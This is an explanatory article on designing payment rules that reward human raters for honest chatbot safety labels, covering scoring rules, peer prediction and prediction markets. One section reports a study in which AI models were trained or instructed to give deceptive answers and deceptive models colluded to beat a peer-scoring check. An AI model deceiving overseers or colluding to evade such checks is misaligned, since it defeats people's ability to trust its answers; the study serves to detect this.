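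Small stakes weaken the rule further. A rater who reports a confidence ten percentage points from their real one loses, on average, 1% of the maximum payment, or a tenth of a cent on a ten-cent bonus, and few people will think harder about their confidence for that. The quadratic rule also rewards effort only weakly. On a balanced set of gold questions, someone who enters 50% throughout gets 0.75 of the maximum without reading the questions, and a careful rater who is 90% sure each time averages 0.91. The difference is 0.16, whereas paying the same maximum for each correct yes-or-no answer would give a difference of 0.40. The employer could widen the gap by subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by four, but a rater who gave a wrong answer with 100% confidence would then lose three times the maximum payment.

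### Paying in chances to win

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) offers a way around risk aversion. Under this rule, a rater's score determines their chance of winning a fixed prize rather than the size of the payment. Suppose a rater enters a 70% chance that a reply is harmful, and it is. The squared error is 0.09, so the rater wins the prize if a random number between 0 and 1 is larger than 0.09, which happens 91% of the time.

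Under the binarized rule, the quadratic scores in the table become chances of winning. A rater who is 70% confident wins 79% of the time by entering 70% and 78% of the time by entering 60%. Since the only outcomes are winning and not winning, even a cautious person should want the higher chance. Economists adopted the rule quickly for this reason, and because it did better than the quadratic rule in early experiments.

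### When explaining the payments made reports less honest

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. In each of ten rounds, they told students at the University of Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn over a blue one, such as three in ten, so that they would know what the students believed. The students then had to state the chance that the urn was red, which an honest participant could do by repeating the number.

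Every group was told that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning the $8 prize. One group of 60 students also saw the exact chance of winning with each urn as they moved a slider, while another group of 60 did not. Students who saw these figures misreported the known probability 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the others. The gap was wider when the true probability was not 50% (52.8% against 20.3%). The false reports of students who saw the figures also tended to err toward 50%.

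Danz and colleagues think hedging explains much of this. A participant who knows the chance of red is 80% can enter 70% instead. That lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The gain looks bigger than the loss, but the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. One student mostly stayed near 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Measured attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

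Further groups helped to narrow down the cause:

- A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning cut false reports to 32.5%. That drop could be due to chance, but the pull toward 50% disappeared.
- Participants who began without the figures but learned their chance of winning after each round misreported 21.7% of the time in the first two rounds and 34.2% in the last two.
- Another 162 people chose directly among the pairs of lotteries, without any question about beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

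The ordinary quadratic rule failed in the same way. In an online test, people who saw its payments misreported 39.2% of the time when the true chance was not 50%, compared with 25.6% for people who did not see them.

Repeating a known number is far easier than judging a chatbot's reply. Danz and colleagues also gave participants a task that takes more thought, showing them balls drawn from the chosen urn and asking for an updated probability. The effect was smaller in this task but still present. Of informed participants' answers, 33% were more than 15 points from the correct one, compared with 25% to 28% in most other groups. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, informed participants entered exactly 50% four times as often as the group without figures.

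For safety labels, the temptation to hedge would be strongest where harm is rare. If a rater thinks a reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, entering 11% instead lowers their overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises their chance of winning if the reply is harmful from 2% to 21%. If the employer reviews everything above 10%, such hedging would fill the queue with replies that raters thought were almost certainly safe.

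The distortion can also hide differences between groups. In a separate experiment, 74 students estimated their chance of winning an arithmetic contest without seeing the payment figures. Men's estimates were 15 points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. Among another 68 students who did see the figures, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. An employer could similarly miss a real difference in how sure nurses and laypeople are about medical replies.

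### How far the finding holds

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull toward 50%. Their reanalysis supports the original calculations but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

Healy and Kagel got a different result when participants worked in teams and discussed their answers by chat. On easy questions, very few teams misreported under the binarized rule, even when they knew the payments. Healy and Kagel attribute the errors on hard questions to confusion, and the chats contained little sign of deliberate manipulation. When they repeated the Danz experiment, the results depended on the design of the screen, so the live display of winning chances beside the slider may have caused some of the misreporting, rather than the rule itself. Most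 people in their study also told the truth under a rule that did not reward it.

Two online comparisons more closely match raters' working conditions. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) found that participants reported the probabilities they were given just as accurately, on average, for a flat fee as under complex payment rules, and that the flat fee took the least time. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the binarized rule took more time and effort than simply asking and led to larger errors. Skill with probabilities did not prevent those errors. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, reviewed a wider set of experiments and concluded that the most popular methods discourage honest reports.

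These results make it hard to recommend a binarized rule with a full display of its payments, but they don't show that employers can stop paying for accuracy. In most of these tests the experimenters supplied the probability, so participants had little to gain by lying and little work to do. A rater who must spend three minutes looking up a drug interaction needs a reason to do it, which an unpaid question about confidence doesn't provide.

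### Betting on a jackhammer

Méndez Méndez and colleagues ran an experiment closer to labelling. They hired 300 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker listened to 20 ten-second recordings of overlapping city sounds and said whether each recording contained a jackhammer. The clips were deliberately hard, with drills and idling engines that sound like jackhammers.

A third of the workers answered only yes or no. Another third also stated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. Both groups earned 20 cents for each correct yes-or-no answer. The slider had no effect on pay, so workers had no financial reason to state their confidence honestly.

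After answering, the remaining workers chose five times between a bet that their answer was right and a lottery with a known chance of winning, which rose from 50% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. The computer picked one of the five choices at random and paid 24 cents if the worker won it. Someone who is 65% sure should bet on their answer over the 50% and 60% lotteries, then switch to the lottery for the other three choices. That gives them a 74% chance of winning, compared with 65% for always betting on the answer and 70% for always taking the lottery. The point where workers switch shows how confident they are, so they don't have to name a number.

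Workers in both confidence groups gave more accurate yes-or-no answers than those who answered only yes or no. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the slider and the bets. The slider produced slightly better confidence figures for individual workers, but the difference was only borderline significant. Since the slider worked about as well without paying for honest confidence, the improvement probably came from the extra question, which made workers pause and let them change their first answer. The researchers suggest the same explanation but kept no logs that could confirm it.

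Combining several workers' labels gave a different ranking. Averaged confidence identified jackhammers better than averaged yes-or-no answers at every group size, up to ten workers. The slider and the bets did about equally well in small groups, but the bets did better in larger ones. This advantage is less certain than the individual results because the researchers compared the curves without testing whether the gap could be due to chance.

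Asking about confidence added little time. The median worker took 6.5 minutes with no confidence question, 7.2 with the bets and 7.7 with the slider, although the last two times each come from a separate sample of only 20 people. The researchers estimate that the question adds about 10% to the cost of labelling and improves the yes-or-no labels as much as hiring a second worker for every clip. On a task that takes five seconds, the question would be a much larger share of the work.

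The bets also rewarded effort less than ordinary pay did. A worker who guessed could earn an average of 16.8 cents per clip by taking the lotteries, while one who was 90% sure could expect 21.6 cents, or 4.8 cents more. With ordinary pay of 20 cents for each correct answer, the more confident worker could expect 8 cents more.

### What to tell raters

Raters first need to know what event the probability refers to. The question "How likely is it that our pharmacist marked this reply harmful?" names an event the employer can check, whereas raters asked "How harmful is this?" may score severity instead.

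The instructions should then say, truthfully, that raters will earn most on average by entering what they really believe. A short description of the payment can follow, with the full formula on a linked page. Danz and colleagues tested another group who read a description of the lottery without any table of chances. These participants misreported 24.5% of the time, about as often as those who read nothing. Of the 60 students who saw no figures, only one asked for the details afterwards. The details should still be available, because many raters already work under rules that nobody has explained, and another hidden formula would give them less reason to trust the employer.

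Hiding the figures won't work forever. Within four rounds, students who saw their winning chances after each round were misreporting as often as the fully informed group, and a regular rater sees far more results than that. An employer could pay a weekly total without showing what each label earned, and send feedback on calibration, such as "of the replies you marked as 90% likely to be harmful, our experts found 70% harmful".

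Simpler questions may help more than better explanations. Danz and colleagues suggest asking only whether a probability is above the cut-off that matters, or which of a few ranges it falls in, because a wrong choice then costs the rater more. Breaking the question into steps may also help. Hao and Houser (2012), in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that a step-by-step "clock" measured beliefs more accurately than asking for a number when enough participants did not understand the method.

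An employer that reviews every reply with more than a 10% chance of harm could let raters choose between a prize if the reply is harmful and a 10% chance of the same prize. A rater who thinks the warfarin reply has a 40% chance of being harmful should choose the first option, and the reply then goes to the pharmacist.

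## How can honesty be rewarded when nobody knows the right answer?

Gold questions and proper scoring rules both need a reference answer, which many items lack. An employer can still compare a rater's label with other raters' labels for the same item, and peer prediction bases payment on that comparison. Such payment rules are hard to design because raters can also agree without reading the items.

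### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays a rater when their label matches that of another randomly chosen rater. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game where two strangers saw the same picture and scored if they typed the same word. The game was easy to explain and produced picture labels cheaply. Waggoner and Chen, in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, treat its success as a paradox because it seems to need none of the assumptions behind more elaborate methods.

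Output agreement works badly for safety items because one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and honest raters are right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. An honest rater also enters "safe" on 82% of items, so a rater who enters "safe" every time without reading the replies matches an honest rater as often as another honest rater would, and two raters who both do this always match.

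If only 2% of replies are harmful, a rater who enters "safe" without reading matches a colleague 88% of the time, compared with 82% for one who works honestly. Under this rule, raters are also paid less often for honestly reporting harmful replies, which the employer most wants to find. Because harmful replies are so rare, a rater who judges a reply harmful should realise that most such judgments are false alarms. The chance that a colleague will also enter "harmful" is only 22%, so entering "safe" pays more than three times as often.

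The problem is worse for raters who know more than their colleagues. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type just "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. A pharmacist rating the warfarin reply alongside people with no medical training has the same reason to withhold specialist knowledge.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

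When two raters give the same label to a single item, an employer can't tell whether they read it or both entered a default answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) showed in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that the employer can distinguish the two cases by comparing labels across several items. Two raters who always enter "safe" agree as often when one labels a recipe and the other a tax question as when both label the same item. Raters who read the items agree more often on the same item than on different ones. The employer can therefore pay for agreement on a shared item and subtract the agreement between labels of different items.

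Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, write out a version of the rule. For two labels it comes to

score = (1 if the two labels match, otherwise 0) − (*h*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + *s*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub>).

Here *h*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of "harmful" and "safe" among one rater's other labels, and *h*<sub>2</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the same shares for the colleague. All four shares are counted over items that only one of the two has seen.

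With 10% of replies harmful, two honest raters agree on 82% of shared items. Across different items they agree 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18 = 70.5% of the time, so their average score is 0.82 − 0.705 = 0.115. If both raters always enter "safe", they score 1 − 1 = 0. If only one of them does so and the other is honest, they average 0.82 − 0.82 = 0. A rater who flips a coin also averages zero.

Each label counts toward the rater's pay twice, once when its own item is the shared one and again when it helps to set the deduction for other items. On average, then, a label earns the chance that a colleague entered the same thing for this item, minus the chance that they entered it for some other item:

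| Rater's judgment | Label entered | Colleague enters the same for this item | Colleague enters the same for another item | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | "Harmful" | 50% | 18% | +0.32 |
| Harmful | "Safe" | 50% | 82% | −0.32 |
| Safe | "Safe" | 89% | 82% | +0.07 |
| Safe | "Harmful" | 11% | 18% | −0.07 |

A rater who finds harm now has a clear reason to report it, even though a colleague is as likely to disagree as to agree. This holds even when only 2% of replies are harmful.

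Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when everyone works hard and reports honestly, no rater can gain by being the only one to change, and that no other equilibrium pays any rater more. The result holds for raters of different ability, as long as each does at least as well as a coin flip when trying. The items must also be similar, with the same base rate, and raters' mistakes must be independent. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) adds that any two raters' judgments must be positively correlated. A devout rater and one who enjoys mocking religion might not meet that condition on a batch of religious jokes.

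Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended the idea to more than two labels and named it correlated agreement. Suppose raters choose between "safe", "mildly harmful" and "severely harmful". Two labels count as agreeing if two raters give them to the same item more often than chance would predict, so "mild" from one rater and "severe" from another may well earn a point. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains that the rule needs as few as two raters and two items, but the employer must know which pairs of labels count as agreeing. If "mild" and "severe" agree with exactly the same labels, the score treats them as one label, and raters have no reason to tell them apart. Shnayder and colleagues also offer a version that learns the pairs from the raters' reports, but its guarantee is slightly weaker.

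Another fix is the peer truth serum, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes as a generalisation of output agreement. The version that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown give divides the payment for a match by how common the label is. In the 10% example, matching on "harmful" would pay about four and a half times as much as matching on "safe".

### What the correction costs, and what it misses

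Under correlated agreement, honest raters get low scores when harmful items are rare. If two honest raters each have accuracy *a* and a fraction *b* of items are harmful, their average score is 2*b*(1 − *b*)(2*a* − 1)². At 90% accuracy, that is 0.32 when half the items are harmful, 0.115 when 10% are, and 0.025 when 2% are.

Suppose labeling an item carefully takes three minutes, which is worth 50 cents at $10 an hour. To make that care worthwhile, the employer must pay more than $4.30 per point at a 10% base rate. At a 2% base rate it must pay about $20 per point, and a single disagreement would then cost a rater about $16. Pay would even out over hundreds of items, but few people would accept the job on those terms. The employer would do better to fill half the batch with replies that a cheap filter flags as suspicious, which would lower the required pay to about $1.60 per point.

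The rule also cannot correct for ignorance that raters share. If no lay rater knows that warfarin and ibuprofen interact, they all enter "safe" and collect the payment for agreeing. Suppose lay raters mark 18% of all items "harmful" but only 5% of them would object to this polite reply. A pharmacist in the same pool then expects to lose 0.13 by correctly entering "harmful" and to gain 0.13 by entering "safe". The assumption that raters make mistakes independently is therefore demanding, and pairing pharmacists with other pharmacists would come closer to meeting it.

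### The original method

Scoring raters against each other with some allowance for chance is an older idea than correlated agreement. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, called their version the peer-prediction method. Raters enter only a label. The employer converts each label into a forecast of what another rater will enter, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule.

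In one example of the peer-prediction method, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A buyer who disliked the product should still see a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so a simple payment for agreement would tempt them to say they liked it too. The method instead treats a report of "disliked" as a forecast that the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking the product, and "liked" as a forecast of 71%. Under the logarithmic rule, the disappointed buyer's expected score is −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one. Multiplying the scores by a large enough number makes it worth the buyer's effort to form an opinion.

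The employer must know all three percentages, and the rater must agree with them. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings. They also warn about raters who know something that the report form doesn't cover. An economist on a mixed review panel may have a good idea how the computer scientists will judge a proposal, and can gain by shifting a report toward the computer scientists' likely opinion.

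The method is also open to collusion. In the batch with 10% harmful replies, under the quadratic rule, honest raters average 0.87, while raters who all enter "safe" score 0.99 every time, because the employer forecasts that the comparison rater will enter "safe" and that rater always does. Miller and colleagues propose choosing the comparison rater at random after all the labels are in, and having an outside expert investigate suspicious patterns. They also show how to make the payments among raters sum to zero, so that no group can profit as a whole at the employer's expense, but raters could still all enter "safe" to avoid reading the replies.

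### The Bayesian truth serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need for the employer to know the percentages in advance. Each rater answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted, so a minority opinion can earn a high score.

Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, in *Game of Duels*, give the formula. For a rater who chose answer *k*,

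score = ln(*x*<sub>*k*</sub> / *ŷ*<sub>*k*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x*<sub>*j*</sub> ln(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> / *x*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here *x*<sub>*j*</sub> is the share of raters who chose answer *j*, *y*<sub>*j*</sub> is this rater's prediction of that share, and *ŷ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The first term, the information score, is positive when the rater's answer is more common than the raters collectively predicted. The sum after it, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

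Suppose 100 raters judge the joke about religion. Thirty find it harmful, and each of them predicts that 40% will say so. The other seventy find it harmless and predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is 20.1% for "harmful" and 76.6% for "safe", which gives these scores:

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
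| "Harmful" | 30% | 20.1% | +0.40 | −0.02 | +0.38 |
| "Safe" | 70% | 76.6% | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.16 |

People in the minority earn more here because their view was more common than the group expected. The seventy would have scored higher by entering "harmful", but they could not have known that beforehand.

Raters have a reason to answer honestly because of how they predict other people's answers. Someone who finds the joke harmful treats their own reaction as evidence about others, and so expects more objections than someone who finds it harmless does. Each rater therefore thinks that the others, on average, underestimate how common the rater's own opinion is. The information score rewards answers whose popularity others underestimate.

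Prelec's proof assumes that raters start with the same beliefs about the population and differ only because of their own reactions to the item. Lehmann points to public datasets in which people's starting beliefs were often very different. The proof also needs a very large number of raters per item, whereas employers usually buy three or five labels. Later versions work with two or three raters, but Dasgupta and Ghosh note that one of these, the robust truth serum, pays the most when everybody gives the same answer without reading the item. The original doesn't prevent this either. Its scores sum to zero, so a group that labels every item "safe" and predicts that everyone will do so earns as much on average as an honest group, for less work.

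Few raters could follow the formula, and employers don't usually show it to them. Instead, according to Cvitanić and colleagues, they tell raters that the scoring makes honesty their best choice. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and objects that the promise holds only if everyone else is honest and all the assumptions are met. Most experiments on the truth serum have tested this assurance rather than the formula.

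### Correcting for a colleague's mistakes

Peer methods can also pay raters for reporting probabilities. A surrogate scoring rule scores a rater's stated probability against another rater's label, then corrects the score for how often such labels are wrong.

Suppose colleagues mislabel 10% of harmful replies and 10% of safe ones. Let *S*<sub>H</sub> be the rater's ordinary quadratic score if the reply is harmful and *S*<sub>S</sub> the score if it is safe. The employer pays the rater (0.9*S*<sub>H</sub> − 0.1*S*<sub>S</sub>)/0.8 when a colleague enters "harmful" and (0.9*S*<sub>S</sub> − 0.1*S*<sub>H</sub>)/0.8 when the colleague enters "safe". A rater who enters a 70% chance of harm has ordinary scores of 0.91 and 0.51, which become payments of 0.96 and 0.46. If the reply is harmful, the colleague labels it correctly nine times in ten, so the rater's average payment is 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 ×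 0.46 = 0.91. The rater would earn the same if scored against the correct answer, so reporting an honest probability is still the best strategy.

The employer can estimate raters' error rates by including some gold questions, whose answers are already known. If raters make mistakes independently, the employer can instead estimate the rates from how often three or more raters agree. But if raters tend to make the same mistakes on one kind of item, as lay raters do on drug interactions, the correction uses the wrong error rate for those items, and the pharmacist is again penalized for answering honestly.

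Proxy scoring uses a better stand-in for the truth, such as the average of many people's estimates, and leaves out the correction. Lehmann describes a forecasting test by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people recruited online each made ten predictions. Some were paid more for coming close to the predictions of a separate team of proven forecasters. This group was more accurate than people whose pay didn't depend on their answers, and about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes. But Lehmann notes that the group had reason to think the team they were predicting was better informed than they were. An employer that scored ordinary raters against each other couldn't count on the same result.

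### Agreeing on something cheaper than the truth

Correlated agreement makes it pointless to enter "safe" every time, but raters can still agree without doing the work. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown studied students who grade each other's essays. A student can judge an essay's length, layout and grammar at a glance. If all the students grade on length, they agree on each essay and give different essays different grades, the pattern that correlated agreement rewards.

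Suppose half of all chatbot replies run to more than 200 words, and that length has nothing to do with harm. Raters who mark only the long replies "harmful" agree on every shared item and on half of all pairs of different items. They score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than four times the 0.115 that honest raters earn. Labeling by any feature that everybody notices scores higher than honest work if the feature appears in about 6% to 94% of replies. Raters wouldn't have to coordinate, because tired people who skim for the word "weapon" will agree by accident.

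Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that no rule based only on raters' reports can always prevent raters from agreeing on an easily observed feature, such as length, instead of judging harm, unless the employer knows the statistical pattern of honest judgments beforehand. Without that knowledge, the employer can't tell agreement about harm from agreement about length. Gao and colleagues' model assumes that the feature takes no effort to observe, looks the same to every rater and is unrelated to quality, though they say the results extend to milder cases. Earlier proofs that honest reporting earns the most, including Dasgupta and Ghosh's, assume that a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about the item.

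### Trick or treat on Mechanical Turk

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people find these arrangements in practice. It was the first controlled online test of a peer prediction rule, with nearly 2,000 workers on Mechanical Turk. The researchers chose a generalisation of Miller's method because its payments fit in a small table.

In the game, the players were children collecting sweets at Halloween. The house they visited was equally likely to be one that gave M&M's to 20% of callers or one that gave them to 70%, and the remaining callers got gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown paid each player based on all the players' claims. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together, without talking, but they could see a summary of each other's past claims. The instructions made clear that players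 could claim to have received either sweet.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Games that ended honestly | Games that ended in a fixed pattern of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 5% | About 46% (all "M&M's") |
| Three players, both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | Under 4% | 36% (all "gummy bears") |
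| Four players, a three-to-one split pays most | $0.90 | $0.80 | None | Under 5% (three to one) |
| Four players, unanimous claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | None | Under 2% (all "M&M's") |

Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. When both sweets paid equally, players settled on gummy bears, although the researchers had hoped that equal payments would stop them from settling on either. Some players explained afterwards that gummy bears were the obvious choice because they were slightly more common. The four-player rules stopped most groups from coordinating but didn't produce honesty. More than half the players under the three-to-one rule answered almost at random.

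Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although they had nothing to gain by it.

This result counts heavily against paying for peer agreement where honesty is easy, as it was here and in most of the tests of scoring rules. Gao, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that peer prediction might compare better where honesty takes much more work than playing strategically. Honest labelling often does take much more work. The players also met the same partners round after round, which an employer can avoid by changing the pairs. The experiment did not test correlated agreement, under which players who all gave the same answer would have earned nothing.

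A study of opinion polls had a more encouraging result. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling platform and found that the two could perform about equally well. People who answer a poll on a public question usually have an opinion already, so this result also provides little evidence about whether peer scores would make a rater read a long reply.

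### Random checks by a trusted judge

An employer with even a few trusted judges can use them to discourage raters from agreeing with each other without doing the work. One option is to have a judge label a random sample of items, score raters against the judge on those, and score them against each other on the rest. A simpler option is to keep the judge's checks but pay a flat amount for the remaining items.

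Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that the simple scheme needs fewer checks than the hybrid, even though the hybrid gives raters some incentive on every item. Their proof covers all the peer prediction rules they knew of that could be used in the hybrid. The simple scheme also gives a stronger guarantee, because honest work is then a rater's best choice whatever other raters do.

An invented example shows why. Suppose each point of score is worth $1, careful reading costs a rater 2 cents an item, and the judge is 90% accurate. Raters who go by length earn 50 cents on every item scored against peers and, on average, nothing on items scored against the judge. Honest raters average 11.5 cents on both kinds, or 9.5 cents after the cost of reading. Under the hybrid, going by length pays the group more until the judge checks 81% of items. With flat pay on unchecked items, going by length earns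 nothing extra, and checking just over 17% of items is enough to make honesty pay better. Raising the value of a point to $10 cuts that share to under 2%. Under the hybrid, the share never falls below 77% however much a point is worth, because a higher value also raises the reward for agreeing about length.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale required. They also proved that under their own rule, even a small chance of being paired with a trusted rater makes honest work essentially the only stable outcome. That protection fails in the example above because the unchecked items pay so well that judging by length can remain worthwhile even with frequent checks.

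Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a version of the simple scheme, with teaching assistants as the judges, worked well over three years in a large university class. Those students were earning marks, so the result may not carry over to paid raters. Lehmann similarly concludes from a review of more than 25 mechanisms that peer comparison should not be used where an employer can check the truth, and that the evidence doesn't yet support using it elsewhere.

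Random checks don't suit matters of taste, such as the joke about religion. An employer is probably better off paying a flat rate for these opinions and repeating some items to check workers' attention.

### Peer prediction among AI models

Recent work applies the method to AI models instead of people. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, wanted a way to detect misleading answers from a model that is too capable for its overseers to check. Several models answer the same question, and a small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after it reads another's. The model whose answer the expert has read scores

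ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer).

If reading an answer raises the expert's estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that answer scores ln 10, or about 2.3. An informative answer should help the expert predict even other models' mistakes, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can guess where others will go wrong.

The researchers used about 37,000 questions from 85 fields and used the correct answers only to measure results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores over those with low ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

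Small experts were also better at telling honest models from ones instructed to deceive. Direct judging did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, but peer scores still worked when it was 100 times the size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer makes its estimate worse and earns a lower score.

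The method was much less reliable in other conditions. For single answers, a 7-billion-parameter judge's scores matched correctness better than peer scores with any expert, and peer scores from an expert of that size tended to be higher for wrong answers. The correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

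Collusion also remained a problem. In groups of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones when they made up at least half the group. The method resisted collusion better with a much smaller expert, but results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive. The proofs cover only a model that deceives alone.

These experiments show that peer scores can pick out useful training examples for a model, but not that they can motivate a person to be honest. In the detection tests, a prompt or earlier training had already determined whether each model would be honest, so no model was choosing its answers based on what it would earn. Human raters, unlike these models, may also be tempted to skip three minutes of reading, and they can agree on a shortcut with colleagues.

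The models' answers also contained 300 to 1,000 words of reasoning, which gave the expert much more information than a human label, which may be the single word "safe". An employer could ask raters to justify each label in a paragraph and score that paragraph the same way, but Qiu and colleagues did not test this on people, and a rater could have a chatbot write the paragraph.

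## How can a prediction market produce labels?

Checking a random sample of items gives raters a reason to be careful, but the employer still has to combine several raters' labels on each unchecked item. A prediction market combines raters' judgments through the same process that pays them. Participants buy and sell shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price of a share serves as the group's estimate of how likely the event is.

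### Trading on a verdict

For the warfarin reply, the event would be "our pharmacist marks this reply harmful". The employer opens a market on each reply in a batch, and raters trade until the markets close. The employer then picks some of the replies at random and sends them to the pharmacist, whose verdicts settle the trades on those replies. The employer cancels the trades on the other replies, returns the raters' money and keeps each closing price as the label. If a share that pays $1 if the event happens last sold for 80 cents, the label is "80% likely to be harmful".

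As with other random checks, raters have to take care over every reply because the sample hasn't been chosen when they do their work. The employer can then draw the sample using a public source of random numbers. At fifteen minutes per reply, the pharmacist would need 250 hours to review 1,000 replies and 25 hours to review a sample of 100. The design assumes that a good forecast of a careful expert's verdict is more useful than a direct verdict from someone who skimmed the reply.

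### Hanson's market maker

An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller for every trade, and few chatbot replies would attract both. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule puts a computer program, called an automated market maker, on the other side of every trade. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, set out how it works. Let *h* and *s* be the numbers of "harmful" and "safe" shares that raters have bought so far. The program keeps a running total called the cost function,

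*C*(*h*, *s*) = *b* ln(e<sup>*h*/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*s*/*b*</sup>),

and a rater who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of the next "harmful" share is

price = e<sup>*h*/*b*</sup> / (e<sup>*h*/*b*</sup> + e<sup>*s*/*b*</sup>).

The two prices always add up to 1. The employer chooses the liquidity, *b*. The larger *b* is, the more shares raters must buy to move the price.

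Take a liquidity of 10 and a market that opens at 0.5. A rater who thinks there is an 80% chance of a "harmful" verdict buys "harmful" shares until the price reaches 0.8. That takes 10 × ln(0.8/0.2) = 13.86 shares, which cost 10 ln 5 − 10 ln 2 = 9.16 points. If the pharmacist marks the reply harmful, each share pays one point and the rater gains 4.70. If not, the rater loses the 9.16. The expected gain is 0.8 × 4.70 − 0.2 × 9.16 = 1.93 points, and the same rater would do worse by stopping at any other price:

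| Rater stops at | Shares bought | Gain if judged harmful | Loss if judged safe | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.05 | 1.82 | 2.23 | 1.01 |
| 0.70 | 8.47 | 3.36 | 5.11 | 1.67 |
| 0.80 | 13.86 | 4.70 | 9.16 | 1.93 |
| 0.90 | 21.97 | 5.88 | 16.09 | 1.48 |
| 0.99 | 45.95 | 6.83 | 39.12 | −2.36 |

This works because the trade is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. The gain of 4.70 equals 10 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.5), and the loss of 9.16 equals 10 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.2). Each rater receives the logarithmic score of the price they leave minus the score of the price they found. They can't change the price they found, so their best choice is to move the price to the probability they believe is correct.

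The subtraction also limits what the employer can lose. Suppose another rater moves the price from 0.8 to 0.9 and the verdict is "harmful". That rater gains 1.18, and the two raters together gain 5.88, the same as one person would have earned by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9. The employer pays only for the total improvement, however many people trade. If the market opens with all *n* possible verdicts equally likely, the employer can lose at most *b* ln *n*, which here is 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 points.

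An opening price of 0.5 wastes money when harm is rare. If only 2% of replies are harmful, a rater who lowers every price to 0.02 without reading anything earns an average of 5.95 points per examined reply, most of the available money. The employer should instead open at the base rate of 0.02. Its expected loss then falls to at most 0.98 points per examined reply, and raters can earn those points only by telling harmful replies from safe ones. The employer can still lose 39 points on a harmful reply, but only one reply in fifty is harmful.

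### How few replies can the judge examine?

If the judge examines one reply in a hundred, a rater's expected gain falls from 1.93 points to 0.02, which is too little to justify spending three minutes on a reply. The employer can restore the incentive by making each point worth more.

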